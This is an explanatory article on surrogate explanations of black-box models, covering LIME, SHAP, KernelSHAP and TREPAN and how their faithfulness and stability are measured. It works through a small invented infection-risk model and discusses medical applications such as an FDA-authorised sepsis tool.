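# Surrogate explanations of black-box models: how faithful they are, how faithfulness is measured, and whether explainable networks diagnose less accurately

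## Black-box models, surrogates and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A black-box model is a predictive model whose outputs people can query but whose computation they cannot follow. For example, a hospital computer may take in a patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory values and return a risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, without showing how it calculated that risk. Explainable AI is the field that tries to explain how such models produce their outputs. One of its most common methods is to build a surrogate. An analyst fits a simple model, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree, to the complex model's outputs and presents the simple model as the reason for them.

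Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks are usually too complicated, while COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use in parole and bail decisions, is secret. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, adds Jenna Burrell's point that a user may lack the training to understand a model that a specialist could follow.

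People want explanations largely because good test results are not enough to decide whether to act on a prediction. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) recall a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training and validation data. A model that uses the number will score well on both without learning anything about disease. The accuracy figure would not reveal this, but a list of the model's reasons would, because it would include "patient ID". Ribeiro and colleagues had doctors in mind as well as engineers. In their opening illustration, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare these reasons with what is known about flu.

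It is less clear whether clinicians need such lists. Hildt describes a neural network that analysed calls to the Copenhagen emergency dispatch centre and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. On recorded calls, the network had identified more of the arrests than the dispatchers had, and faster. Yet in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received the alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those without them. Dispatchers tended to neglect the alerts, perhaps because they came without reasons. But nobody has studied the dispatchers' motives, and the network also raised a fairly high number of false alarms. Some of the writers Hildt cites doubt that explanations do much to improve either trust or the quality of decisions.

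### Explaining a finished model, or building one that explains itself

A surrogate is a post-hoc explanation, which means that a separate procedure produces it after training, without changing the model. Many such procedures are also model-agnostic. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they would work equally well on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a program whose code a company keeps private.

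The alternative is to restrict the model from the start so that the explanation is part of the computation. Logistic regression and short decision trees already work this way. Designers can also build a neural network to do the same, for instance by making it predict named clinical findings first and then derive the diagnosis from those findings alone.

Rudin argues for restricted models in high-stakes decisions because any useful surrogate must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. A surrogate that agrees with the model for nine patients in ten gives a wrong account of it for the other one, and the doctor does not know which patient that is.

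Ribeiro and colleagues accept that nothing short of a complete description of a model is likely to be completely faithful to it, so they ask only that an explanation be right in the vicinity of the case at hand. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, also start from the fact that every approximation loses information. They conclude that faithfulness has to be a matter of degree, and that researchers should work out when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs. They warn advocates of inherently interpretable models that the claim of interpretability has to be tested. For example, researchers once took attention weights, the numbers by which some language networks weigh the words of a text, to be a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that.

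### Fidelity, faithfulness, plausibility and stability

A surrogate is global if the analyst fits it over all cases and local if the analyst fits it around one. Its *fidelity* is the measured agreement between its outputs and those of the black box on a stated set of inputs. For yes-or-no answers, fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree. For probabilities, Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures the disagreement as an average squared difference,

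D = E[(g(X) − f(X))²],

where f is the black box, g is the surrogate and X is an input drawn from the population of cases on which the analyst chooses to compare them. A smaller D means higher fidelity. The choice of population belongs to the definition, because the same surrogate can agree closely with the model on one set of cases and poorly on another.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation is correct about which inputs the model depends on, and how. *Plausibility* is how convincing people find the explanation. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when someone reruns the procedure, alters its settings or retrains the model. *Accuracy* is how well the diagnoses agree with what is actually wrong with the patients.

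The patient-ID problem, with invented numbers, shows how these differ. Suppose a cancer clinic issued the ID numbers that begin with 7, so a model classifies a patient as ill whenever the ID begins with 7 and uses no other information. It diagnoses 80 of 100 test patients correctly. An analyst who sees only the model's inputs and outputs fits a surrogate, "ill if the patient has lost weight", which matches the model's output for 95 of the 100.

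The surrogate's fidelity is then 95%, but it is not faithful at all, because the model would return the same answer whatever the patient weighed. The rule is still plausible, because weight loss is a well-known sign of cancer. The surrogate and the model disagree on five patients, and exactly one of the two is right about each, so the surrogate is correct for between 75 and 85 patients. It might diagnose better than the model, but that would not make it a better explanation of the model.

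The analyst draws a fresh sample of records and fits the surrogate again. If the new rule is "ill if the patient has night sweats", the explanation is unstable, even though the model has not changed. If every new sample produces the weight-loss rule again, the explanation is stable but still wrong. The hospital needs the faithful explanation, that the number begins with 7, even though any doctor would find it absurd.

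These properties are easy to confuse because in practice nobody has the true answer to compare with. Hildt reports a study by Shad and colleagues, who trained three image networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. All three exceeded 82% accuracy on test scans, but LIME, a surrogate method, highlighted partly different brain regions for each. We can't tell from the highlighted scans whether the networks rely on different regions or LIME's explanation of at least one network is inaccurate.

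Jacovi and Goldberg point out that users cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether users make better decisions does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would perform better, even though the highlights contain no information about how the model works.

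According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers still assess faithfulness indirectly, through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

### From extracted trees to the hospital screen

Researchers have fitted readable models to unreadable ones for about as long as neural networks have been in practical use, and medicine was an early application. In 1988 Saito and Nakano described a medical diagnostic system based on a neural network, with a method for extracting rules from it. In 1996 Craven and Shavlik introduced TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN grows a decision tree from the network's classifications and needs no knowledge of the network's internal structure. When too few real training cases reach a branch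 of the tree, it generates new ones by drawing each feature at random from that feature's own distribution within the limits of the branch, then uses the network to classify them. It always expands the branch with the most potential to increase the tree's fidelity to the network, and in the experiments the trees had at most 15 internal nodes.

Craven and Shavlik reported fidelity, how often the extracted tree agreed with the network, separately from accuracy, how often it was correct. On records of 303 heart patients, the tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases. The tree diagnosed 81.8% of test cases correctly and the network 84.5%, while a conventional tree learned directly from the patient records diagnosed 71.0% correctly. On another task, recognising promoters in DNA, the tree matched the correct answer slightly more often (87.6% of test cases) than it matched the network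 (85.7%).

TREPAN's trees were global, describing the whole model. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), published by Ribeiro and colleagues in 2016, instead fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs on altered copies of a single case. Lundberg and Lee (2017) observed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME and five other methods all produce an explanation of the same form, a sum with one term per feature. They defined an explanation model as "any interpretable approximation of the original model" and proposed SHAP, which sets the terms using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

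SHAP and LIME are now the main methods used to explain medical models. Of the 70 healthcare studies reviewed in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Shiddik, 2026), 38 used SHAP and 21 used LIME. That review included only studies that dealt with explainability, so its figures don't show how common explanation is. In broader collections it is rare. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* found an explicit explanation method in 16 of 169 studies, and *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found one in 40 of 213. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* found that most of the 64 intensive-care sepsis studies that reported an explanation method ranked features across all patients rather than interpreting predictions for individual patients.

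One product does give explanations patient by patient. In April 2024 the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2024), authorised the Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates the risk of sepsis within 24 hours from up to 22 measurements. The agency's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore* (2024), describes a forest of 1,000 decision trees with SHAP values computed for every input. The screen lists the measurements that raise the patient's risk and those that lower it. The summary's sample screen, for a patient with a score of 92 out of 100, lists a slightly raised white-cell count among the measurements that lower the risk. A doctor might well find that odd, since infection usually raises the count. The model may really treat the count this way, or the explanation may misrepresent the model.

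The conditions in the FDA letter do not settle which. They require tests of clinical performance, evidence that users can interpret the results correctly, and enough information on the screen for them to do so. None requires testing whether the listed contributions match what the forest computes. Stability is also hard to judge from the device's output. The software estimates the SHAP values by 100 rounds of random sampling from a fixed seed, so rerunning it on the same patient should return the same numbers, even if a different seed would change them.

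Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed the display to 15 nurses and 15 other providers, with and without SHAP values. The participants read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, said in all 240 that the values improved their understanding of how the algorithm reached its result, and all preferred the version with them. This is good evidence that the display is legible and plausible, but the participants had no way of knowing whether their improved understanding was correct.

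### An example small enough to check

With a forest of 1,000 trees, nobody can check an explanation by eye. With the following invented model, anyone can. It estimates the risk of an infection from three signs, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: fever F, cough C and a raised white-cell count W. Fever and cough are each present in half of all patients, independently of one another. The formula is

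risk = 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C.

The white-cell count is one of the model's inputs but does not appear in the formula. In the patient records, however, the patients with a raised count are exactly those with fever.

| Fever F | Cough C | Raised white-cell count W | Share of patients | Model's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0.7 |

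The prediction to be explained is a risk of 0.7 for a patient with all three signs. The person explaining it cannot see the formula, but can enter any combination of signs and read off the risk, even for a combination that occurs in no record, such as fever with a normal white-cell count. A faithful explanation would show that fever and cough raise the risk only when they occur together, and that the white-cell count has no effect.

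A surrogate is fitted only to the model's answers, which raises the question of whether a doctor can trust it to describe the model. If not, the obvious remedy is a network whose explanation is part of its computation, but researchers disagree about whether such a network must be less accurate. Lundberg and Lee assumed a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Rudin calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary, particularly for data with naturally meaningful features, and reports never having found a high-stakes application that required a complete black box. So we also need evidence on how much diagnostic accuracy a network loses when its designers build it to be explainable.

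## How a surrogate explanation is computed

Methods for building a surrogate differ in which inputs they send to the black box, how much weight they give each input in the fit, and what form the simple model takes. Two methods can therefore return different numbers for the same prediction, even when both are calculated correctly.

### LIME: altered copies of one case

LIME first describes the case as a set of components, each either present (1) or absent (0). The components are words for a text and superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, for an image. The surrogate takes only these ones and zeros as input, even if the black box works on something much less readable, such as numerical codes for words. Ribeiro and colleagues chose this design so that people could understand every term in the surrogate.

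To turn a measurement such as blood pressure into a component that is 0 or 1, LIME divides the measurement's range into bins. By default it uses four, each holding a quarter of the training patients. The component is 1 if a value lies in the same bin as the patient's own value and 0 otherwise. An explanation might therefore list "temperature between 38.1 and 40.2 °C" as a reason for a high risk. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the software's computation mathematically and found that two patients whose measurements fall into the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the black box gives them different risks.

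LIME then makes altered copies of the case. For an image, it greys out some of the patches. For a text, it chooses a random number of distinct words to remove, picks that many at random and deletes every occurrence of each (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*). For a patient record, it picks a random bin for each measurement and draws a value from within that bin. It draws each measurement separately, so the copies ignore correlations between measurements and can combine values that would never occur together in a real patient.

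The black box then produces an output for every copy. By default, LIME makes 5,000 copies of a patient record and 1,000 of an image, according to its documentation. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees, using 5,000 copies. Explaining one prediction by a large image network took them about ten minutes.

The copies of a patient record range over all the training data, so only the next step, weighting, makes the explanation local. LIME gives each copy a weight that shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. For a patient record the weight is

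π = exp(−k / (2ν²)),

where k is the number of measurements that lie in a different bin from the patient's, and ν is the width of the neighbourhood. The default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of measurements. With that setting, a copy that differs from the patient on every measurement still has 41% of the weight of a copy that differs on none. For texts LIME uses a different measure of distance. By default, a copy that has lost half of its distinct words counts about half as much as the full text, and one that has lost three quarters counts about 14% as much. The width is hard to choose well, as Garreau and von Luxburg note in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), because a wide neighbourhood forces the surrogate to describe the whole model and a very narrow one leaves it almost nothing to fit.

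Finally, LIME fits the surrogate. Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole task as one formula:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, π) + Ω(g) ].

In this formula x is the case, f is the black box and G is a family of simple models, usually weighted sums. The letter g stands for any candidate from that family, and "argmin" means the candidate that makes the bracket as small as possible. That candidate is the explanation, ξ(x). The term L measures how badly g reproduces the black box's outputs on the weighted copies:

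L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

The sum runs over all the copies. Each copy appears twice, as z in the form that the black box accepts and as z′ in ones and zeros. The other term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero if g uses at most K components and to infinity if it uses more, which rules out longer explanations.

Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues choose them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refit the surrogate with only those components. The current software keeps ten features by default. It fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients a little, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that the shrinkage makes virtually no difference with 5,000 copies and the usual widths. The software returns the coefficients in order of size, the intercept,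 the surrogate's own prediction for the case, and R², the share of the variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate reproduces.

### Fitting the infection model by hand

The invented infection model, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C, where F is fever and C is cough, has so few possible inputs that sampling is unnecessary. The patient has all three signs, so the model gives a risk of 0.7. LIME draws each yes-or-no feature independently, at the rate it occurs in the training data. Each sign is present in half of the patients, so all combinations are equally frequent. The white-cell count never changes the output, so its coefficient is zero and only the four combinations of fever and cough need to be considered.

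Suppose that all four have equal weight, as they would in a very wide neighbourhood. (Giving the nearer combinations more weight would change the coefficients.) The surrogate has the form

g = b₀ + b₁F + b₂C,

and the best fit is the one with the smallest sum of squared errors. Setting the derivatives of that sum to zero gives three conditions. The errors must add up to zero over all four combinations, over the two with fever, and over the two with cough:

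4b₀ + 2b₁ + 2b₂ = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7 = 1.0

2b₀ + 2b₁ + b₂ = 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8

2b₀ + b₁ + 2b₂ = 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8

Subtracting the third line from the second shows that b₁ = b₂. The first line then gives b₀ = 0.25 − b₁. Putting both into the second line gives 0.5 − 2b₁ + 3b₁ = 0.8, so b₁ = 0.3 and b₀ = −0.05. The surrogate is

g = −0.05 + 0.3F + 0.3C.

| Fever F | Cough C | Model's risk | Surrogate | Model minus surrogate |
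|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | +0.15 |

The result agrees with a formula from Garreau and von Luxburg. When all copies have equal weight and each feature has two bins, a feature's coefficient is twice the difference between the average output when that feature has the patient's value and the average output overall. For fever that is 2 × (0.4 − 0.25) = 0.3, which equals the average risk with fever, 0.4, minus the average risk without it, 0.1. For the white-cell count it is 2 × (0.25 − 0.25) = 0.

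### Shapley values

SHAP uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a game's payoff among its players. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff v(S) for each group S of features is the model's average output when only the features in S are known.

Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so "unknown" needs a definition. According to the SHAP documentation, the software replaces each unknown feature with the values it takes in a background set of cases and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee originally defined v(S) as the average output over cases that share the known values, and used the replacement method as an approximation for independent features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two definitions agree only if the features are independent. The features in the infection example are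 dependent, and the original definition would give some of the credit to the white-cell count because it always accompanies fever.

Replacement values give the patient's payoffs. If neither sign is known, the average risk is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.25. If only fever is known to be present, cough is present half of the time, and the average risk is (0.1 + 0.7) / 2 = 0.4. The average is also 0.4 if only cough is known to be present, and the risk is 0.7 if both are.

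The credit for fever depends on whether it becomes known before or after cough. If fever comes first, it raises the average risk from 0.25 to 0.4, a gain of 0.15. If it comes after cough, it raises the average from 0.4 to 0.7, a gain of 0.3. The Shapley value is the mean gain over both orders, (0.15 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.225. The same calculation gives 0.225 for cough. The two values add up to 0.45, the difference between the patient's risk and the average risk, 0.7 − 0.25.

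For M features the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S that does not contain feature i, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is the gain when feature i joins the group. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that, in a random order, the members of S come before i and all the others come after it. With two features, it equals 1/2 both for the empty group and for the group with one member, so for fever the formula gives

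φ = ½ · (0.4 − 0.25) + ½ · (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.075 + 0.15 = 0.225.

Knowing the white-cell count never changes v(S), so its Shapley value is zero.

Other rules could also divide up the 0.45. Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley's rule by proving that it is the only one that gives each feature a single number and meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction (local accuracy), a missing feature must receive nothing (missingness), and a feature's contribution must not fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to every group as before (consistency). The proof applies only after someone has chosen v, and Sarpong and Commey regard that choice as often the most consequential in the calculation.

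### KernelSHAP: the same values from a regression

A calculation of Shapley values from the formula takes at least 2ᴹ operations, as *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) notes. For a model with 22 inputs, the most that the Sepsis ImmunoScore uses, there are about 4.2 million groups. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by turning the problem into a weighted regression like LIME's. The surrogate is again a sum,

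g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁′ + … + φ_M z_M′,

but now each zᵢ′ is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is unknown, and the surrogate has to reproduce the payoffs v. A group with s known features has the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ (M choose s) · s · (M − s) ],

where "M choose s" is the number of different groups of that size. For the empty group and the full group the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, which means that the surrogate must match both exactly. Software either builds these two conditions into the calculation or substitutes a very large weight. The authors of *shapr* (2025), a software package for Shapley values, suggest a million.

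In the infection example, the empty group fixes φ₀ at 0.25 and the full group requires the two contributions to add up to 0.45. Two groups remain, fever alone and cough alone. Each has the weight 1 / (2 · 1 · 1) = ½ and the payoff 0.4. The regression therefore has to minimise

½ · (0.25 + φ_F − 0.4)² + ½ · (0.25 + φ_C − 0.4)².

Replacing φ_C with 0.45 − φ_F turns this into ½ · (φ_F − 0.15)² + ½ · (0.3 − φ_F)². This is smallest at φ_F = 0.225, halfway between 0.15 and 0.3, so φ_C is also 0.225. These coefficients are the Shapley values again. KernelSHAP gets them by fitting a linear model, which makes it a surrogate method in the same sense as LIME.

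*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) traces the result, which predates explainable AI, to a 1988 proof by Charnes and colleagues. Lundberg and Lee mention in a footnote that they came across the econometric version while preparing their paper. The result holds only for this set of weights. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that LIME's usual weights divide non-linear effects among the features noticeably differently.

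The regression saves time because the software can fit it to a sample of the groups. By default, KernelSHAP evaluates the model 2M + 2,048 times, where M is the number of inputs, so 22 inputs require 2,092 evaluations. To measure the sampling error, Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, estimated the values for one prediction about a person's income 250 times. Almost all the error was random rather than systematic, and they could reduce the random error by pairing every sampled group with the group of all the remaining features. Since version 0.47, the software has by default selected ten features and given the others a value of zero, so with 22 inputs at least twelve would show no contribution, whatever their true Shapley values.

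For the same model and the same patient, LIME gives fever a contribution of 0.3 and SHAP gives it 0.225. LIME compares having a fever with not having one, while SHAP compares knowing that the patient has a fever with not knowing, in a population where half of the patients have one. SHAP's contributions must also account for the patient's full risk, whereas LIME's surrogate need not match that risk and here returns 0.55 instead of 0.7.

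### Trees and rules for the whole model

The simplest global surrogate is built from the original training data, without altered copies. The analyst replaces the true diagnoses with the black box's outputs and trains a readable model on the result. *ReasonX* (2026) does this in a few lines of code that train a neural network, use it to classify the training cases and fit a decision tree at most three questions deep to those classes. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), the same substitution works for programs that search for the best tree or rule list (a series of if-then rules) within a size limit.

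Suppose the infection model diagnoses an infection whenever the risk is above 0.5. A tree that tests first for fever and then for cough reproduces every diagnosis. But a tree that tests for a high white-cell count instead of fever also reproduces every diagnosis in the patient records, because fever and a high count always occur together there. The analyst cannot tell from the records alone which tree matches the model, and has to query the model about a patient who is not in them, one with fever, a cough and a normal white-cell count.

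An ordinary decision tree chooses its later questions from less and less data, because each question splits the remaining cases. TREPAN can generate artificial patients to add to the real ones, and Craven and Shavlik had it consider at least 1,000 cases, real or generated, before choosing any question.

To decide which branch to extend next, TREPAN scores each one as

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree already agrees with the network. A branch that receives 40% of cases and is right about the network for 90% of them scores 0.04. A branch that receives only 10% of cases but is right for half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN extends it first. It stops extending a branch once it is confident that nearly all cases there belong to one class, or when the tree reaches its maximum size.

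TREPAN's questions can also combine several conditions, in the form "are at least m of these n true?". The tree for the infection model then needs only one question, whether fever and cough are both present (m = 2, n = 2). In the heart-disease experiment, TREPAN's trees had an average of 11.8 questions, compared with 17.5 for the conventional trees that Craven and Shavlik trained on the patient records.

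Some black boxes have a perfect global surrogate. The combinatorial optimisation survey describes a method by Vidal and Schiffer (2020) that turns a forest of decision trees into the smallest single tree that gives the same output for every input. That tree may still be too large to read, and even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases.

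Language models can now do the querying too. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote global surrogates for 32 clinical prediction models, typically in 16 minutes each. On the log-odds scale, its surrogates differed from the clinical models by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.186 for an analyst's surrogates. Its surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's, and about 25 of the 128 were products of two features. Some had more than 300 terms, and Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that nobody can be expected to follow a sum with hundreds of terms.

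### What the numbers are supposed to mean

Amoukou and Brunel (2026) observe in *Regional Explanations* that little research has established exactly what LIME and local Shapley values estimate, except for linear and additive models. The table therefore gives the meaning each number is intended to have.

| Method | What it takes in | What it returns | Intended meaning of the number | Result for the infection model |
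|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | One case, the model's outputs on altered copies, training data for the bins, a neighbourhood width | An intercept and a short list of coefficients | How much the output changes near this case when the feature has the patient's value rather than another | −0.05; fever 0.3, cough 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP | One case, the model's outputs on mixtures of that case with background cases | A base value and one contribution per feature | The feature's share of the gap between the average output and this prediction | 0.25; fever 0.225, cough 0.225 |
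| Global surrogate tree | Many cases, the model's output for each, a limit on size | A tree of questions with a class or value at the end of each branch | The output the model gives to cases that reach the end of that branch | Infection if fever and cough are both present, otherwise none |

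## How the choice of sample points distorts the explanation

Before fitting anything, LIME and SHAP need settings for how much weight to give distant copies of the patient, which combinations of values the copies may contain, and how many copies to draw. These settings are usually the software's defaults. Changing any of them can change the explanation even though the model stays the same.

### How wide the neighbourhood is

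In the infection model, risk = 0.1 + 0.6 · F · C, fever had a LIME coefficient of 0.3 when all combinations of signs had equal weight. Now multiply a copy's weight by w for every sign on which it differs from the patient, where w lies between 0 and 1. A smaller w means a narrower neighbourhood. Copies with a cough then carry a share 1/(1 + w) of the total weight. Fever raises the risk by 0.6 in those copies and by nothing in the others, so its coefficient is

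0.6 / (1 + w).

| w | Coefficient of fever | Surrogate's risk for the patient (model: 0.7) | Surrogate's risk for a person with neither fever nor cough (model: 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 0.74 (LIME's default for three features) | 0.34 | 0.59 | −0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.68 | −0.28 |

Each coefficient is the best fit for its own neighbourhood. With a narrower neighbourhood, the surrogate matches the model more closely for this patient but less closely for people with neither sign.

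The width can also remove an important feature from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg showed that when the black box is linear, LIME's coefficient for each feature is proportional to the rate at which the output changes with that feature. Features that the model ignores therefore get zero, apart from sampling noise. But the factor of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width. They tested the model f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which ignores its eight other inputs. At a width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the model depends equally strongly on both. At a width of 0.53, the coefficient of x₂ vanished but that of x₁ did not.

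The width ν at which a feature vanishes is given by

ν² = σ² · (x − m) / (m − μ),

where x is the patient's value, m is the midpoint of the bin that contains it, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the training values. (If the right-hand side is negative, no such width exists.) Suppose the training temperatures have a mean of 37.0 °C and a standard deviation of 1.0, and the patient's temperature of 37.5 lies in a bin from 37.0 to 37.7. The midpoint is 37.35, so ν² = 0.15/0.35 and ν is about 0.65. Nearer copies count for more, so the weighted average temperature of the copies lies somewhere between the training mean and the patient's own temperature. At this width it falls exactly on the midpoint of the bin. Copies inside the bin and copies outside it then have the same average temperature, so a linear model returns the same average output for both. Temperature gets a coefficient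 of zero, however strongly the model depends on it.

That analysis used a simplified LIME. Garreau and von Luxburg later found that in the software's default version, the number of bins can cancel a linear model's coefficients, but the width cannot. They explained a case from the middle of evenly spread training data. With four bins, the coefficients were clearly different from zero. With five, the case fell into the central bin, the copies below it balanced the copies above it, and all ten coefficients were almost zero.

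For nonlinear models, the width matters in the default version too, and can reverse a coefficient's sign. Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest's predictions for German credit applicants at two widths, one half of the other, and 20% of the coefficients changed sign. A twofold difference is more than the slight modification they describe, but an analyst would have no obvious reason to prefer either width. Garreau and von Luxburg advise wide neighbourhoods, where the coefficients stabilise, and consider the default satisfactory. However, a wide neighbourhood makes the explanation less local.

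No width is right for every purpose. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, all fit a simple function to the model around a case. The methods differ only in the neighbourhood they use and in how they measure error. Han and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem. Any family of simple functions has a smallest worst-case error over all possible inputs, which is the error of its best member. However well an explanation from that family fits one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least that large.

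For the infection model and a sum of fever and cough, this smallest error is 0.15. For every possible surrogate, the sum of the errors (model minus surrogate) for the two combinations in which fever and cough agree is 0.6 higher than the sum for the two in which they differ. At least one of the four errors must therefore be 0.15 or larger in size. The equal-weight surrogate is off by 0.15 for all four combinations. The surrogate for w = 0.25 is off by only 0.02 for the patient, but by 0.38 for a person with neither sign.

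Han and colleagues also showed this with a neural network that predicted life expectancy. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important, and counted a small change in the output as a success. LIME and KernelSHAP did best when those features were set to zero, and two methods that use the network's gradient did best with added random noise. The researchers conclude that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without first specifying a neighbourhood. A doctor who wants to know what would happen if this patient's fever went down needs a different neighbourhood from a doctor who wants to know why the patient scores higher than the rest of the ward.

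### Patients who could not exist

Because LIME draws each feature separately, half of its copies of the infection patient have a fever without a raised white-cell count, or a raised count without a fever. Neither combination occurs in the records. This does no harm in the invented model, because its formula holds for every combination. A real model has been trained only on real patients, and its outputs for patients very different from those may be more or less arbitrary.

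Burger measured how often altered records break physical constraints, using census data on age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly working hours. Three procedures each generated 5,000 altered records from each of 250 people's records. When the procedure added independent random noise to every feature, 72.86% of the altered records broke a constraint, mostly because a gain or loss became negative. When the noise preserved the correlations between features, 73.20% did. The third procedure drew from the 150 most similar real records, and none of the records it produced broke a constraint.

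Most of these violations occur because symmetrical noise turns a zero into a negative number half of the time. If a person has no capital gains and no capital losses, at least one of the two figures is therefore negative in 75% of the altered records. Correlated noise has the same problem because it also spreads in both directions from zero.

These percentages don't apply to LIME as people usually run it. With its default bins, LIME draws values between the smallest and largest in the training data, so it cannot produce a negative capital gain if the data contain none. Burger also ran LIME's own sampler without binning on six census features, none of them gains or losses, and only 0.211% of the copies broke a constraint. But values that are each possible can still form an odd combination. A detector flagged 35.9% of LIME's copies as unusual, compared with 10.1% of unused real records.

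The combinations are odder when the features are more closely related. In breast-cancer data, Burger altered mean radius and mean perimeter, which are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise put 66.4% of the altered pairs in regions with few real cases, compared with 11.7% for noise that preserved the correlation. For radius and texture, which are only weakly correlated, the figures were 7.5% and 7.3%.

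Burger also tested whether odd combinations of feature values change the explanation. The model was a random forest trained on the six census features. Burger fitted LIME's surrogate to samples of similar real records, then refitted it after shuffling each feature's values among those records, which breaks the links between features but keeps the values themselves. Shuffling changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of the 250 cases. Drawing a fresh sample without shuffling changed it in 8%, so chance alone does not account for the difference.

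The surrogates' agreement with the forest on nearby real records barely changed, with an average squared difference between 0.0064 and 0.0066 throughout. An analyst who checked only this agreement would not have noticed that the explanations had changed. With LIME's own sampler, the top feature differed in 90% of cases and the average squared difference rose to 0.0172. That sampler also spreads its copies much more widely, so Burger does not attribute these results to the odd combinations alone.

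### True to the model or true to the data

One remedy is to sample only combinations of feature values that occur in the records. Applying it to Shapley values has led to a dispute about what an explanation is for.

The two sides disagree about how to fill in the unknown features. Researchers call the SHAP software's method, which draws them from all patients, independent, marginal or interventional sampling. They call the method in Lundberg and Lee's original definition, which draws them only from patients who share the known values, conditional or observational sampling. For the patient with all three signs, the two methods give these average risks:

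| Signs known to be present | Independent sampling | Sampling as in the records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fever | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cough | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| White-cell count | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Fever and white-cell count | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cough and white-cell count | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Fever and cough | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.7 |

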